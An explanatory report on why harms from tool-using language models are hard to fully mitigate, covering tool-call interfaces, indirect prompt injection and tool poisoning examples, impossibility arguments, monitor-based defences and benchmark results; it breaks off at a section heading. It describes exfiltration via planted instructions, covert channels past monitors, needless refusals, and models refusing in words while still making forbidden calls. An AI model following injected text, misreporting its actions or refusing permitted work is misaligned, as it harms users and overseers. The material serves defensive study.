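# Safety of tool-using language models: why tool integration is hard to fully mitigate

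## How a language model uses tools, and how harm can follow

A large language model is a program that takes in text and continues it one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. By itself it can only write text, so it cannot look up today's weather, read a mailbox or delete a file. Developers therefore connect models to tools, which are ordinary software such as search engines, databases, mail accounts and code interpreters. The model writes a request in an agreed form, other software carries it out, and the result is returned to the model as more text. An agent is a model that repeats this process in a loop, calling tools, reading the results and choosing the next step. An agent whose main tool is search is called a search agent.

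Tools matter for safety because they give the model's output direct effects. A chatbot that drafts a fraudulent letter still needs a person to send it, while a model with an email tool can send it itself. Tools also bring in text from strangers, since anyone could have written a search result or an incoming email.

### The tool-call loop

A tool call consists of a tool's name and a set of arguments, for instance a search tool and the words to search for. The model writes the call and does not execute it. The rule in Anthropic's *How tool use works*, a guide for developers who build on the company's Claude models, is that "the model never runs anything on its own". OpenAI's *Function calling* divides the exchange into five steps, and other developers' systems follow much the same order:

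1. The application (the software in front of the user) sends the model the user's request along with a description of each tool on offer.
2. The model replies with a tool call, or with several.
3. The application runs the tool with the arguments from the call.
4. The application sends the model a second request, which contains the descriptions, the original question, the call and the result.
5. The model writes its answer, or it writes another call and the application goes back to step 3.

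A tool description is the text and parameter list that explain what a tool does and how a model can call it. It enters the model's context, which is everything the model reads before it writes the next token. OpenAI inserts tool descriptions into the system message, the opening text in which a developer sets out how the model should behave, so whoever writes a tool description writes part of the model's instructions. Anthropic's *Define tools* describes a similar arrangement.

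Sometimes the model's provider runs the tool instead of the application. For example, Anthropic runs web searches on its own servers, and one request from a developer can trigger several searches before a reply comes back. The developer usually gets a record of the searches only after they have finished, when it is too late to stop them.

### One search, from question to answer

Llama 3.1 is a family of models that Meta released in 2024 for anyone to download. It is a good example because Meta's *Llama 3.1* documents the exact text that passes in and out of the model.

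For example, a user might ask for the current weather in Menlo Park, California. The application first assembles a single block of text, starting with a system message. This message contains the lines `Environment: ipython` and `Tools: brave_search, wolfram_alpha`, the date the model's knowledge ends (December 2023), today's date, and the sentence "You are a helpful assistant". The user's question follows. Reserved markers called special tokens show where each message begins and ends and which role it belongs to. The last marker opens the assistant's turn, and the model continues from there.

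Brave Search needs no description here, since Meta trained the model to use it. The model's continuation begins with a marker that signals a tool call. Then comes a line of code such as

`brave_search.call(query="current weather in Menlo Park, California")`

and a marker for the end of the message. Meta keeps a separate marker for the end of a turn. With the end-of-message marker, the application knows that the model needs a result before it can go on; with the end-of-turn marker, it knows that the answer is complete.

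The application recognises the call, sends the query to Brave and receives results, such as a line from a weather site that reads "Menlo Park: 68°F, clear". It then builds a new block of text that contains the entire first block, word for word, followed by the model's call and a message with the role `ipython` (Meta's label for tool output) containing the weather line. The new block ends with a marker that opens the assistant's turn again. The model then writes "It is 68°F and clear in Menlo Park" and the end-of-turn marker, or another search call if the results are not useful.

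The line from the weather site is now in the same text as the user's question, separated from it by a role marker. If the site's owner had written a command instead of a temperature, the command would have reached the model in the same way.

The loop also has no step that checks the final answer against the tool's result. In another of Meta's worked examples, the user asks about the weather in San Francisco, and the model calls the tool with that city. The tool returns a forecast that doesn't include a place name, and the final answer gives the weather in Menlo Park. An editor may well have made this mistake rather than the model, but the software around the model would have passed it on either way.

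### How call interfaces differ

The format of a call, together with the software that checks it, runs it and returns the result, makes up the call interface. Llama 3.1 alone has several. Its two built-in tools, Brave Search and the mathematics service Wolfram Alpha, take calls in the Python-like form above. With the code interpreter switched on, the model can write any Python program it likes as its "call". For other tools, a developer can paste a description into the prompt and ask for a reply in JSON, a plain-text notation for named fields and values. A weather call then looks like this:

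`{"name": "get_current_conditions", "parameters": {"location": "San Francisco, CA", "unit": "Fahrenheit"}}`

The developer can also invent a format. Meta's example puts the arguments inside a made-up function tag and explains the tag to the model in the system message. The marker at the end of a call depends on whether the system message includes the `Environment: ipython` line. Meta leaves developers to test whether tool definitions work better in the system message or the user's message, and warns that the smallest model in the family cannot reliably hold a conversation while its prompt contains them. A safety check that looks only for JSON would miss a call that the same model writes in Python.

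OpenAI's function calls also use JSON. The developer defines each function by a name, a description and a schema, which specifies the arguments the function accepts and their types. Each call has an identifier, which the result must include. A schema can rule out a malformed date, but not a correctly formed email address that belongs to a thief instead of a colleague.

A model can also write code that calls many tools. Anthropic's *Code execution with MCP* gives the example of a user who wants a meeting transcript copied from Google Drive into a customer record in Salesforce. If the model calls each tool directly, the transcript passes through it twice, first as a result and then as an argument, which could add 50,000 tokens for a two-hour meeting. If the model instead writes a short program that calls both tools, the program can pass the transcript from one to the other without putting it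 in the model's context. The model can also look up only the tool descriptions it needs, which in Anthropic's example cuts 150,000 tokens to 2,000. This helps safety because the model reads less text written by strangers, but it also adds the risk of running programs that a model wrote. Anthropic notes that this requires a sandbox (an isolated environment with limited access) and monitoring.

The "MCP" in that title is the Model Context Protocol, a common standard by which outside servers offer tools and their descriptions to a model. Anthropic launched it in November 2024. By July 2026 developers were downloading its main software kits close to half a billion times a month, according to Model Context Protocol (2026). Under Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), the part of the specification that deals with tools, an application sends a server the message `tools/list` and gets back names,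 descriptions and schemas. To use a tool it sends `tools/call` with a name and arguments. A few of the details bear on safety:

- A server's list of tools may change over time, so the set that a user approved last week need not be the set on offer today.
- Tool names are unique only within one server. Two servers can each offer a tool called `search`, and the application has to keep them apart.
- Applications must distrust a tool's annotations (a server's own notes on how its tool behaves) unless they come from a trusted server.
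- A person should always be able to refuse a call, but this is a recommendation, and the protocol does not impose any particular way for users to interact with tools.

A model can also operate a computer through its screen instead of through typed function calls. In OpenAI's *Computer use*, the application sends the model a screenshot, the model returns a list of actions such as clicking, typing or scrolling, and the application performs them and sends a new screenshot. Developers don't have to write a tool description for each website, because any page that a person can operate becomes, in effect, a tool. But the screenshots can contain written instructions. OpenAI advises developers to treat everything on screen as untrusted and to accept only the user's direct instructions as permission. Anthropic acknowledges in *Computer use tool* that Claude will in some circumstances follow commands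 on a web page or in an image even when they conflict with the user's.

### Three sources of harm

In January 2025 OpenAI released Operator, an agent that uses a web browser by clicking and typing. The *Operator System Card* (2025), the safety document for that release, sorts the risks by whether the user, the website or the model is at fault. The same division works for other tools if "website" includes anyone who controls a tool's output or description.

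A user may ask for something harmful. OpenAI gives the example of a request to order a regulated chemical for home delivery, which its Operator agent declined. *It Lied to a Doctor to Buy Poison Ingredients* (2026), a study of agents that operate real apps on real phones, also covers less dramatic misuse, including fake traffic and the manipulation of reviews. Tools let a model post a fake review as well as write one.

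A stranger may place instructions in text that the model reads. If the instructions are in content that a tool returns, the attack is called indirect prompt injection, and it works if the model follows them as though they came from the user. *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents*, a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, describes an email with hidden text instructing the recipient's mail agent to gather sensitive messages and forward them to the attacker. An attack that puts the instructions in the tool's description is called tool poisoning. Invariant Labs, the security company that coined the term, demonstrated it in its *MCP Security Notification* with a tool for adding two numbers. The tool's description also instructed the model to read private files on the user's computer and covertly pass their contents to the tool in an extra argument.

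A model can also misuse a tool without an attacker's involvement. Before adding safeguards, OpenAI ran Operator on 100 everyday tasks, such as shopping and managing email, and counted 13 harmful errors. A user could have undone eight within minutes. The other five included an email to the wrong person and a medication reminder with the wrong date. Later models can make more serious mistakes because users trust them with more. eWeek's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol Accused of Deleting Files, Production Data* describes an internal OpenAI case in which a user approved deleting three specific virtual machines (computers simulated in software). The model could not find them and deleted three others instead.

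The model should respond differently in each of these cases. It should decline a harmful user's task. It should ignore instructions planted by a stranger and, where it safely can, carry on with what the user wanted, so refusing in that case is a partial failure. When it is unsure of its own next step, it should stop and ask. In OpenAI's test of this behaviour on 607 tasks, Operator asked for confirmation in 92% of the cases that needed it. A good score on one of these problems is only weak evidence of how well a model handles the other two.

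### Measures and baselines

Most tests of harmful requests report a violation rate, the share of harmful test requests on which a system breaks its safety policy. If a system breaks the policy on *V* of *H* harmful requests, the rate is *V/H*. The false refusal rate is the share of harmless test requests that the system declines. If it declines *R* of *B* harmless requests, the rate is *R/B*.

A violation rate is of little use without a false refusal rate, because a system that refuses every request has no violations. On OpenAI's standard refusal test, Operator and GPT-4o, the chat model underneath it, both avoided disallowed output 100% of the time. But GPT-4o needlessly refused in 10% of cases, while Operator, which OpenAI had deliberately tuned to be cautious, did so in 45%. Lowering one rate does not always raise the other. In OpenAI's *o3 CUA System Card*, which covers a later Operator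 built on a stronger model, refusals of illicit tasks rose from 97% to 100% while needless refusals fell from 30% to 13%.

The usual measure for attacks by strangers is the attack success rate, the share of attacks that reach their goal. This rate is meaningful only alongside the number of attempts. For one test, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) divides successful attacks by the total number of queries to the model, which gives a rate per attempt. For an attacker who can try again, the relevant figure is the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds. If every attempt has the same independent chance *p* of success, that figure is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*, so a 2% rate per attempt becomes about 64% over 50 attempts. Real attempts are not independent (fifty variants of one bad trick may all fail together), so the formula is only a rough guide to the difference between the two figures.

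All of these rates need a baseline system, something to compare them with. Four kinds are common:

- The same model without tools. This is the comparison that isolates what tools add, provided that the requests and everything else stay the same.
- The same model without safeguards. On 31 prompt injection scenarios, Operator gave way in 62% with no mitigations, 47% with protective prompting alone and 23% in its final form. OpenAI chose scenarios that had fooled older versions of the model, so the figures show progress on known weaknesses better than they show resistance to new ones.
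- An earlier model. On OpenAI's injection tests for search and function calls, where 1 is a perfect score, GPT-5.1 scored 0.423 and GPT-5.6 Sol 0.910. That is a large improvement, and it still leaves room for attacks.
- A competitor's product. Here almost everything differs at once, including the model, the filters around it and the call interface, so a gap between two products rarely reveals its cause.

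This report tests Meta's 2024 claim about Llama 3 that the risks of tool use are hard to mitigate fully because there are many kinds of tools and many ways for developers to build tool calls into a model.

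## Structural arguments that no complete fix is available

One can examine Meta's claim before running any tests by reasoning from how tool-using systems work. Four arguments recur in the literature, concerning the single stream of text that a model reads, the open supply of tools, how harm depends on circumstances, and how harmless calls can combine. If they are sound, they apply to every model with the same design, however well its developer trained it.

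### One stream for instructions and data

The weather search described earlier is an example of the first argument, which runs as follows:

1. A model receives the developer's instructions, the user's request and the results of its tools as one sequence of tokens.
2. Nothing in that sequence enforces a difference in authority. Role markers show where a piece of text came from, but the model has only learned to respect them.
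3. The model chooses its tool calls on the basis of the whole sequence.
4. So a stranger's text can change which tools the model calls, and nothing in the input rules this out.

Security specialists often compare the problem with SQL injection, an attack on databases that take commands in the language SQL. A website might look up a customer by pasting whatever the visitor typed into a command, so a visitor who types a fragment of SQL instead of a name can make the database run it. The remedy is a parameterised query, in which the site sends the command with a placeholder for the name and sends the name separately. The database then never treats whatever fills the placeholder as a command.

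David C's *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published by the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) in December 2025, argues that language models have no equivalent remedy, because a model only ever predicts the next token and makes no internal distinction between data and instructions. Detecting attacks, training models to rank instructions by source and marking data as data all impose that distinction on a technology that lacks it. David C prefers to compare the model to a "confused deputy", a program with special privileges that someone with fewer privileges tricks into using them. Programmers can repair an ordinary confused deputy, but David C calls a language model "inherently confusable" and concludes that designers should concentrate on limiting the damage.

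Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, try to turn the argument into a theorem. They define a property called semantic-faithful control. A model has it if its decisions to refuse, call a tool or write to memory depend only on what untrusted text means and never on how the text is encoded. For example, the same request in plain English and in base64 (a way of writing data as letters and digits) should lead to the same decision. Their proof has three parts:

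- **Source.** Inside the model, every token becomes a vector, a list of numbers. If vectors from trusted and untrusted text overlap, no test on the vectors can always tell the two apart. With equal amounts of each, the lowest possible error rate is ½(1 − *d*), where *d* is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no overlap. A *d* of 0.9 therefore gives 5% errors. For raw tokens some overlap is certain, since "the" gets the same vector whoever wrote it.
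- **Influence.** Untrusted text feeds into the computation that picks the next action. Without this, the model could not answer questions about a web page.
- **Coverage.** The same meaning has endless encodings and training includes a finite number of them. Correct behaviour on those does not guarantee correct behaviour on the rest.

Pant and colleagues conclude that no mechanism inside this shared processing can guarantee the property. They also claim to prove that perfect prevention is impossible, but their proof doesn't support that. The coverage step shows that training cannot certify a model, not that the model will fail, and a model that refused everything would have the property perfectly.

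The overlap between vectors deeper in the network is also an assumption. As support, Pant and colleagues measured a statistical distance between instruction text and user text at five layers of a small Llama 3.1 model. The distance rose from 0.61 at the first of these layers to 0.91, then fell to 0.76 at the last. But this statistic measures how far apart two distributions are overall and cannot show whether they overlap.

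An ordinary chat model with tools fits the theorem's description, at least up to the moment it writes a call. The theorem excludes systems in which an outside program decides whether the call runs, and a developer can add such a program to almost any model. Pant and colleagues also exempt designs that permanently tag each token as instruction or data, such as ASIDE. This exemption is doubtful on their own reasoning, because the text is still an input to the model's choice of action even when a reliable tag identifies where it came from.

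None of this depends on the variety of tools that Meta cited. A model with a single search tool has the same problem.

### An open set of tools

A second argument, closer to the reason Meta gives, is that developers train and test a model with some tools, while users and other companies connect different ones. Good behaviour with the tested tools doesn't guarantee good behaviour with the others, so no developer can vouch for the model in every setting where people will use it.

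The premise about users is true. The Frontier Model Forum notes that some developers offer directories of vetted tools but still let users and businesses add their own, and that an agent may inherit weaknesses from a tool without the developer's knowledge. Even a single tool can expose an agent to hostile instructions from many sources. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025), which concerns an agent built into a web browser, describes the places where the agent may meet such instructions as "effectively unbounded". They include attachments, calendar invitations, shared documents, forums and any web page.

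*Alignment Contracts for Agentic Security Systems* (David, Guarnieri and Gervais, 2026) shows why no procedure for inspecting tools before connecting them can be both correct and complete. A tool could ignore its input, simulate some other program, and attempt a forbidden action only if that program eventually stops. To decide whether the tool is safe, an inspector would have to decide whether the program ever stops. This is the halting problem, which no general procedure can solve.

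The result assumes that tools can contain arbitrary programs, as many can. It has only modest practical importance, because an inspector can reject every tool that is too hard to verify, although this also excludes some harmless ones. A more ordinary obstacle is that many tools run on somebody else's server, where the inspector can't read the code and the owner can change it after the inspection.

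The argument is weakest in moving from "no guarantee" to "no fix". A model that has learned to distrust commands in search results may well distrust them in calendar entries too, and only experiments can show how far such learning generalizes. A company can also limit the set of tools by selling an agent with six built in and no way to add more. The argument is strongest for a model like Llama 3, which users can connect to any tool.

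### Harm that depends on circumstances

*When Tool Outputs Become Commands* (2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to find the quarterly report and send it to Alice. The agent has to search before it knows the file's name, so it must use untrusted text to fill in its next call. The search result might also contain a request to send a copy to attacker@example.com. The requested email and the malicious one would use the same mail tool and attach the same file, and only the recipient would differ.

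The paper therefore distinguishes between a tool result *inducing* a call, meaning that it leads the model to propose the call, and the user's request *permitting* it. A tool result can induce a call that the user's request does not permit, but a system that blocked every call induced by a tool result would also block the email to Alice.

Even knowing the recipient may not be enough to tell whether a tool call is safe. Sending Alice the report is routine while she works for the company but a leak after she has joined a competitor. Similarly, deleting a folder is harmless if a backup exists. The wording of each call is the same whether it is safe or harmful, so a filter that uses only the wording can't distinguish the two. This argument is sound against text-only filters but much weaker against checks that can also consult the staff list or the backup system.

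Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026), in *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections*, argue that even separating instructions from data would not be enough. They use contextual integrity, a theory of privacy on which a flow of information is proper if it fits the norms of its setting. For example, a doctor may send a patient's test results to a specialist but not to the patient's employer. An attacker can misdescribe a flow without issuing a command, for instance by posing as the specialist. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian suggest that an attacker can always construct a context in which a forbidden flow looks legitimate, and that a defender who tightens the norms will block some legitimate flows.

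This is an argument rather than a theorem, and it depends heavily on the word "always". That word seems to require that the attacker can supply or imitate all the evidence the agent uses to judge the context. An agent that phones the hospital on a known number has evidence that the attacker can't easily supply or imitate.

### Formal limits on filters

Several groups have tried to prove that filters must fail, and their assumptions fit tool-using systems to very different degrees.

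In *LLM Censorship*, Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023) start from Rice's theorem, which is related to the halting problem. It implies that no procedure can correctly decide for every program whether its behaviour is acceptable. That would matter for an agent that writes and runs code, although Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem doesn't strictly apply to real computers, because their memory is finite.

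Their second result, unlike the first, covers texts of limited length. Suppose a user asks the model to encode its answer with a cipher that only the user knows. Any innocent-looking text could then be an encoded harmful one, so a filter that judges meaning consistently must allow everything or nothing. The proof assumes that the model can carry out any encoding a user describes. Models working alone make mistakes at this, but a model with a code interpreter need not, so the tool makes the assumption more realistic. The result applies only partly to tool calls, because a cipher can hide only what the tool doesn't have to interpret. A mail server cannot deliver to an encrypted address, so checking an email's recipient still works, but checking its body does not.

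Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, consider a filter that runs much faster than the model behind it. An attacker writes an ordinary-looking prompt and hides a harmful instruction in it using a time-lock puzzle, which is quick to create but takes a long computation to solve. The model has time to solve the puzzle, but the filter doesn't. The difference in speed is realistic, since a filter that needed as much computation as the model would be unattractive. The model is less realistic, because the proof constructs a special one that finds hidden puzzles and follows the instructions inside them. Ball and colleagues concede that this behaviour may be contrived. With an ordinary agent, the attacker would have to include a request to solve the puzzle, which the filter could read.

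Bhatt, Munshi and colleagues (2026), in *The Defense Trilemma*, study a wrapper that rewrites prompts before the model sees them. They give every prompt a danger score and call it safe if the score is below a threshold. The wrapper must leave safe prompts unchanged and be continuous, meaning that it treats similar prompts similarly. Any such wrapper lets through at least one prompt that is not safe. A series of safe prompts can approach a prompt whose score is exactly at the threshold, which does not count as safe. The wrapper changes none of the prompts in the series, so by continuity it cannot change the one they approach either.

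Bhatt and colleagues verified the trilemma's proof with Lean, a program that checks mathematics, but the result has little bearing on agents because few real defences meet its conditions. Most filters refuse a suspicious prompt instead of gently rewriting it, and the theorem explicitly excludes refusals, blocklists, output filters and safety training. The prompt on the threshold may also be harmless. An extension to chains of tools requires the chain to return safe inputs unchanged, which no search engine does.

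### Permitted calls with a forbidden result

A user might ask an agent with a mail reader, a web fetcher and a mail sender to deal with the morning's messages. The inbox holds a confidential contract and a note in which a stranger asks the agent to check a web page for delivery instructions. The agent fetches the page, which contains a request to forward the contract to a certain address for verification, and forwards it. The user had allowed the agent to use all three tools, and no single call broke a rule.

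Removing one tool may not help. If the agent has no fetcher, the stranger can put the whole request in the note. The stranger can also get the contract without the sender, because the fetcher requests web addresses and an address can contain text. If the agent requests a page on the stranger's site and the address includes a sentence from the contract, the stranger receives that sentence. For this reason, some developers stop agents from automatically opening addresses that are not already publicly indexed, according to the Frontier Model Forum.

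Three tools allow 27 ordered sequences of three calls. In 12 of them, the agent reads mail and later makes an outgoing call, either a fetch or a send, which is the pattern the theft needs. Reading a message and replying to it follows the same pattern, so the developer can't ban all 12. With 20 tools, there are 8,000 sequences of three calls and 64 million of six, not counting the possible arguments. *STAC* (2025) constructs attacks of two to six calls in which every call but the last is benign.

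Spera (2026), in *Safety is Non-Compositional*, states the argument formally. If capabilities *A* and *B* together produce a forbidden capability *F*, an agent with only *A* or only *B* is safe, but an agent with both is not. Approving each component separately therefore does not establish that the system is safe. Spera, who works for a company and has a provisional patent on the method, grants that the mathematics is old and that security researchers have studied such combinations for decades. In 900 multi-tool task records from public benchmarks, Spera found that 42.6% contained a step that needed several earlier capabilities at once. This shows that combinations are common in ordinary work, but it does not measure how many are dangerous.

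The large counts make the problem look worse than it is. A developer need not test 8,000 sequences if a single rule covers them all, such as "nothing from the mailbox goes to an address the user has not approved". Spera's own algorithm efficiently computes everything a set of capabilities can reach. The hard part is listing the capabilities correctly. A developer who thinks of the web fetcher as a way to read data may forget that it can also send data, and each new tool adds another chance of such an oversight.

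### What a deterministic check can guarantee

The main reply to these arguments is to stop relying on the model. Ordinary software can check every tool call against a fixed rule and refuse any call that breaks it. This check is deterministic, so the same call with the same history always gets the same decision, and clever wording cannot override it. The NCSC's David C recommends safeguards of this type and relays a simple version from a discussion between two developers, in which an agent's privileges drop to those of the party whose text it is processing. An agent reading mail from strangers would then have only the tools one would give a stranger.

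David and colleagues prove what a check like this achieves. In their example, a company hires an agent to probe its website for weaknesses. The agent's "contract" allows up to 10,000 requests, only to subdomains of example.com and only to fetch pages or their headers. The agent may not touch local files or start programs, and it may send reports only to the operator's dashboard. A monitor checks each attempted action against every clause and the record of earlier actions. If a page on the site hides an instruction to send all findings to evil.com, the model may try to comply, but the monitor blocks the request because evil.com is out of scope.

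The proof is by induction. An empty record satisfies the contract, and at each later step the monitor adds either an action that has passed all the tests or nothing, so the record never breaks the contract. The proof assumes nothing about the model, so it holds even if the model is confused, hijacked or malicious. It also removes much of the concern about inspecting tools in advance, because the monitor judges what a tool attempts at the time.

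The monitor's guarantee holds only if every action passes through the monitor and the software describes each action to it correctly. The guarantee is lost if an agent can get around the monitor or alter its settings. Poireault (2026), in *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns*, reports on a talk by Ariel Fogel, a contributor to the Open Worldwide Application Security Project, a group that publishes security guidance. Fogel described cases in which an agent's own output redefined the limits of its sandbox. In others, a list of approved commands made the attack easier because it already included the commands the attacker needed.

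The monitor can approve commands that serve an attacker because it guarantees only that they follow the rule as written. In the website example, the contract restricts which host a request goes to but not what it contains, so an agent could hide a secret inside a permitted request. It could also signal through the delays between requests. David and colleagues exclude both channels from their guarantee, along with the agent's intentions and any mistakes in the contract.

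Another approach is to permanently remove every tool an injected instruction could trigger as soon as the agent first reads untrusted text. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) proves a "fence theorem" about such an agent. Under certain conditions, a limit on what a reference version of the agent can disclose also applies to the real one. One condition is that the model follows injected instructions on a schedule fixed in advance, but whether a real model follows them depends on what it reads. The fence also limits what the agent can do. An agent that answers mail starts by reading strangers' text, so it would lose its tool for sending mail at the first step.

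Blocking injected calls does not protect the calls that the user wanted. *Relativising Integrity and Robustness* (2026) proves a similar defence theorem and notes that refusing injected requests does not stop an answer supplied by an attacker from reaching a planned call. For instance, if a user asks an agent to pay an invoice, the attacker may be unable to add a payment but able to change the account number that the agent copies into the planned payment.

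Defences also differ in what they are designed to protect. *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (2026) reviews 41 of them. All protect integrity (an attacker shouldn't control what the agent does), 17 also protect confidentiality, and none protects availability. An attack on availability, such as one that sends an agent into an endless loop, may break no rule about recipients or files.

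### Why structure does not give a failure rate

None of these arguments can show how often tool-using systems fail, because even an attack that works only on the millionth attempt defeats a guarantee. Attacks can become much more or less frequent while the underlying weakness stays the same, as happened with SQL injection. According to David C, researchers first described it in the 1990s, but attacks peaked only around 2010, when SQL had become a core part of many websites and few of them had protected themselves. Better default settings and habits have since made it rare. David C fears that prompt injection will rise in the same way as companies add language models to most of their software, this time with no equivalent of parameterised queries to end it.

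The experiments by Pant and colleagues give a small example of the same gap. They tried five injection techniques on Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, two small models with the shared design that their theorem describes. Both models refused all five times, although the attacks changed the wording of the replies. Five attempts are far too few to establish a rate, but they show that a model without a guarantee can still resist an attack.

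OpenAI considers prompt injection "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'", but it expects to materially reduce the real-world risk for its browser agent. It trained a model to find attacks on the agent. In one of these attacks, an email made the agent send the user's resignation to the chief executive when the user had asked for an out-of-office reply. OpenAI then retrained the agent against the new class of attacks and released the update to all users.

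## Experiments that give the same model the same request with and without tools

Developers teach models to refuse harmful requests largely by rating what the models write. To test whether those refusals carry over to tool calls, researchers can give one model the same harmful request in plain chat and again with tools. If the model refuses less often with tools, the cause must be the tools or something added with them, because the model and the request have not changed. Structural arguments do not support this inference because they provide no rates, and attack benchmarks do not because they measure how often a model fails with tools but not whether it would have failed without them. The comparison is weaker if other conditions differ, and adding tools often also changes the instructions, the wording of the request and the scoring method.

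*Mind the GAP* (Cartagena and Teixeira, 2026) summarises the first evidence of a gap, which dates from 2024. Wu and colleagues got past the safeguards of that period's models in over 90% of attempts by forcing them to call a function. In tests by Kumar and colleagues, a browser agent built on OpenAI's GPT-4o pursued 98 of 100 harmful tasks after people rewrote the requests, although the model refused the same requests in chat. *AgentHarm*, which introduced a set of harmful multi-step tasks for agents, scored both refusals and completed harm but did not report how often the two occurred in the same run. These results are poor guides to the size of the gap today because developers have since replaced the models tested, and the first two results came from deliberate attacks.

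### Refusing in text while making the call

In February 2026, Cartagena and Teixeira ran the GAP benchmark, which counts the runs in which a model refuses in words but still makes a forbidden tool call. They tested six models: DeepSeek V3.2, GLM-4.7, GPT-5.2, Grok 4.1 Fast, Kimi K2.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Each model played an assistant in six regulated fields (pharmaceuticals, finance, education, employment, law and computer infrastructure). Each field had four or five mock tools that returned invented records.

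Seven scenarios in each field ask for something forbidden, such as the records of individual patients in a drug trial. Most use a jailbreak, a prompt meant to talk a model out of its rules, for instance by posing as a senior official. Two more scenarios ask only for permitted data, as a control. Cartagena and Teixeira ran every scenario under three system messages. The neutral one told the model to use its tools to help. The safety-reinforced one also told it to check authorisation before each call, and the tool-encouraging one also told it to call the relevant tools before answering. They also varied whether the request named a tool, and whether software ignored, logged or blocked forbidden calls. With three repetitions of each combination, they planned 17,496 runs, of which 17,420 were usable.

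For a run *x*, let *F*(*x*) be the set of forbidden calls that the model attempted, refusal(*x*) mean that its final reply contains a refusal, and pii(*x*) mean that the reply contains planted personal data. With ∧ for "and" and ¬ for "not", the measures are:

- TC-safe(*x*) holds if *F*(*x*) = ∅, so the model attempted no forbidden call.
- T-safe(*x*) = refusal(*x*) ∧ ¬pii(*x*), so the reply refuses and reveals nothing.
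- GAP(*x*) = T-safe(*x*) ∧ ¬TC-safe(*x*), so the reply is safe but the calls were not.
- LEAK(*x*) = ¬TC-safe(*x*) ∧ pii(*x*), so the model made a forbidden call and revealed personal data.

Under the tool-encouraging message, GPT-5.2's final reply was a safe refusal in 266 of about 756 harmful runs, but in 211 of those 266 (79.3%) it had also attempted a forbidden call. Those 211 cases make up 28% of all the harmful runs. The share of refusals accompanied by a forbidden call was lower for the other models, at 7.2% for Claude and between 34% and 53% for the rest of those for which Cartagena and Teixeira give figures. Under the safety-reinforced message, this share ranged from 1.0% (Claude) to 31.3% (DeepSeek), and 219 runs across the six models still combined a safe refusal with a forbidden call.

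These figures may include runs in which the model acted first and refused later, because the scoring uses the final reply, which comes after the tools have returned their results. A model could fetch a patient's record, see that it is confidential and decline to pass it on, and the run would count as a GAP. Cartagena and Teixeira acknowledge this but regard the query itself as the violation. That is reasonable where a rule forbids access, though a model that fetches data and withholds it is less worrying than one that claims to have refused while sending the data elsewhere.

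Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026), in *Before Retrieval Begins*, avoided this ambiguity in a later experiment. They gave seven small open models one tool, which fetched a web page at a given address, and looked for refusals in the same turn as the call, before the model had seen the page. Of the calls the models made in response to harmful requests, 33.6% came with a written refusal, ranging from none for Mistral 7B to 47% for Mistral Nemo. So models sometimes refuse a request in writing while still making the tool call, and a monitor that reads only their replies will miss those calls.

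The GAP benchmark has no chat-only runs, although some later papers describe it as a comparison of chat with tools. Because both of its safety measures come from the same run with tools, it can show that a written refusal is an unreliable sign of what a model did, but not that tools made the model less safe.

The results depend heavily on the developer's instructions. Moving from the neutral to the safety-reinforced system message raised the share of runs without a forbidden call from 31% to 73% for GPT-5.2, and from 80% to 95% for Claude. Across the three messages, this share varied by 21 percentage points for Claude and 57 for GPT-5.2. A test under one system message is therefore weak evidence of how the same model will behave in another company's product.

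Blocking forbidden calls reduced leaks in all six models, by 6 to 31 points under the neutral message, but had no detectable effect on how often models attempted such calls. Cartagena and Teixeira conclude that enforcement catches bad calls without deterring them. However, their test was very unlikely to detect deterrence, because a model discovered the rule only when the software denied a call, and that call already counted as an attempt. They leave the question of whether models keep trying after a denial for future work.

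The mock tools also make some violations hard to judge, because the benchmark measures what a model attempts, while the damage depends on software that the mock tools leave out. In one run, Claude recognised in its reasoning that it was facing a jailbreak and resolved not to help bypass security. It then requested four production secrets, including a database password, on the grounds that the tools had their own access controls. In a company with working permissions, the system might have refused the request and prevented any harm, but without those permissions the model would have exposed the secrets.

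### Avoiding tools and using them safely

A model that never calls a tool can never make a forbidden call, so a high safety score may reflect good judgement or just a reluctance to use tools. Under the neutral message, the GAP results look very different when one counts only the runs in which the model called at least one tool:

| Model | No forbidden call, all runs | No tool call at all | No forbidden call, runs with a tool call |
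|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 80% | 74% | 24% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 33% | 21% | 15% |
| GPT-5.2 | 31% | 22% | 11% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 30% | 19% | 14% |
| GLM-4.7 | 23% | 14% | 11% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 21% | 7% | 14% |

Claude's 80% consists of the 74% of runs in which it made no tool call plus 24% of the remaining 26%. Excluding runs without tool calls narrows the range across models from 21–80% to 11–24%. Cartagena and Teixeira infer that Claude's lead comes mainly from avoiding tools, and that all six models are about equally unsafe when they use them.

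The lead is still meaningful, although the first half of that inference is arithmetically correct. Every request in these runs was harmful, so making no call was often the correct response. Counting only runs with a call excludes cases where the model declined at the start, and so gives it no credit for its best decisions. The 24% figure shows that Claude usually goes wrong once it starts acting on such a request, while the 80% figure is closer to what a company would experience if its users made these requests.

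Harmless requests help distinguish judgement from reluctance, because a cautious model with good judgement still uses its tools freely on them and a reluctant one does not. DeepSeek is an odd example of reluctance, because it made fewer calls of every kind when given the message that encouraged tool use, an average of 1.8 per run instead of 3.4. This raised its share of runs without a forbidden call from 21% to 50%, but among runs with a tool call, the share rose only from 14% to 22%. Nobody has explained why encouragement had this effect.

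Avoiding the tool may not prevent the harm. In the web-page experiment, Mistral 7B fetched the page for only 7.8% of harmful requests, by far the lowest rate of the seven models. It was able to use the tool, since it fetched the page for 95% of harmless requests for a summary. But when it didn't fetch the page for a harmful request, it still gave a harmful answer 64.5% of the time, using what it had learned in training. Its total rate of harmful answers was 67.2%, the third highest of the seven, although a test that counted only tool calls would have ranked it as the safest.

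### Matching a chat request with a tool request

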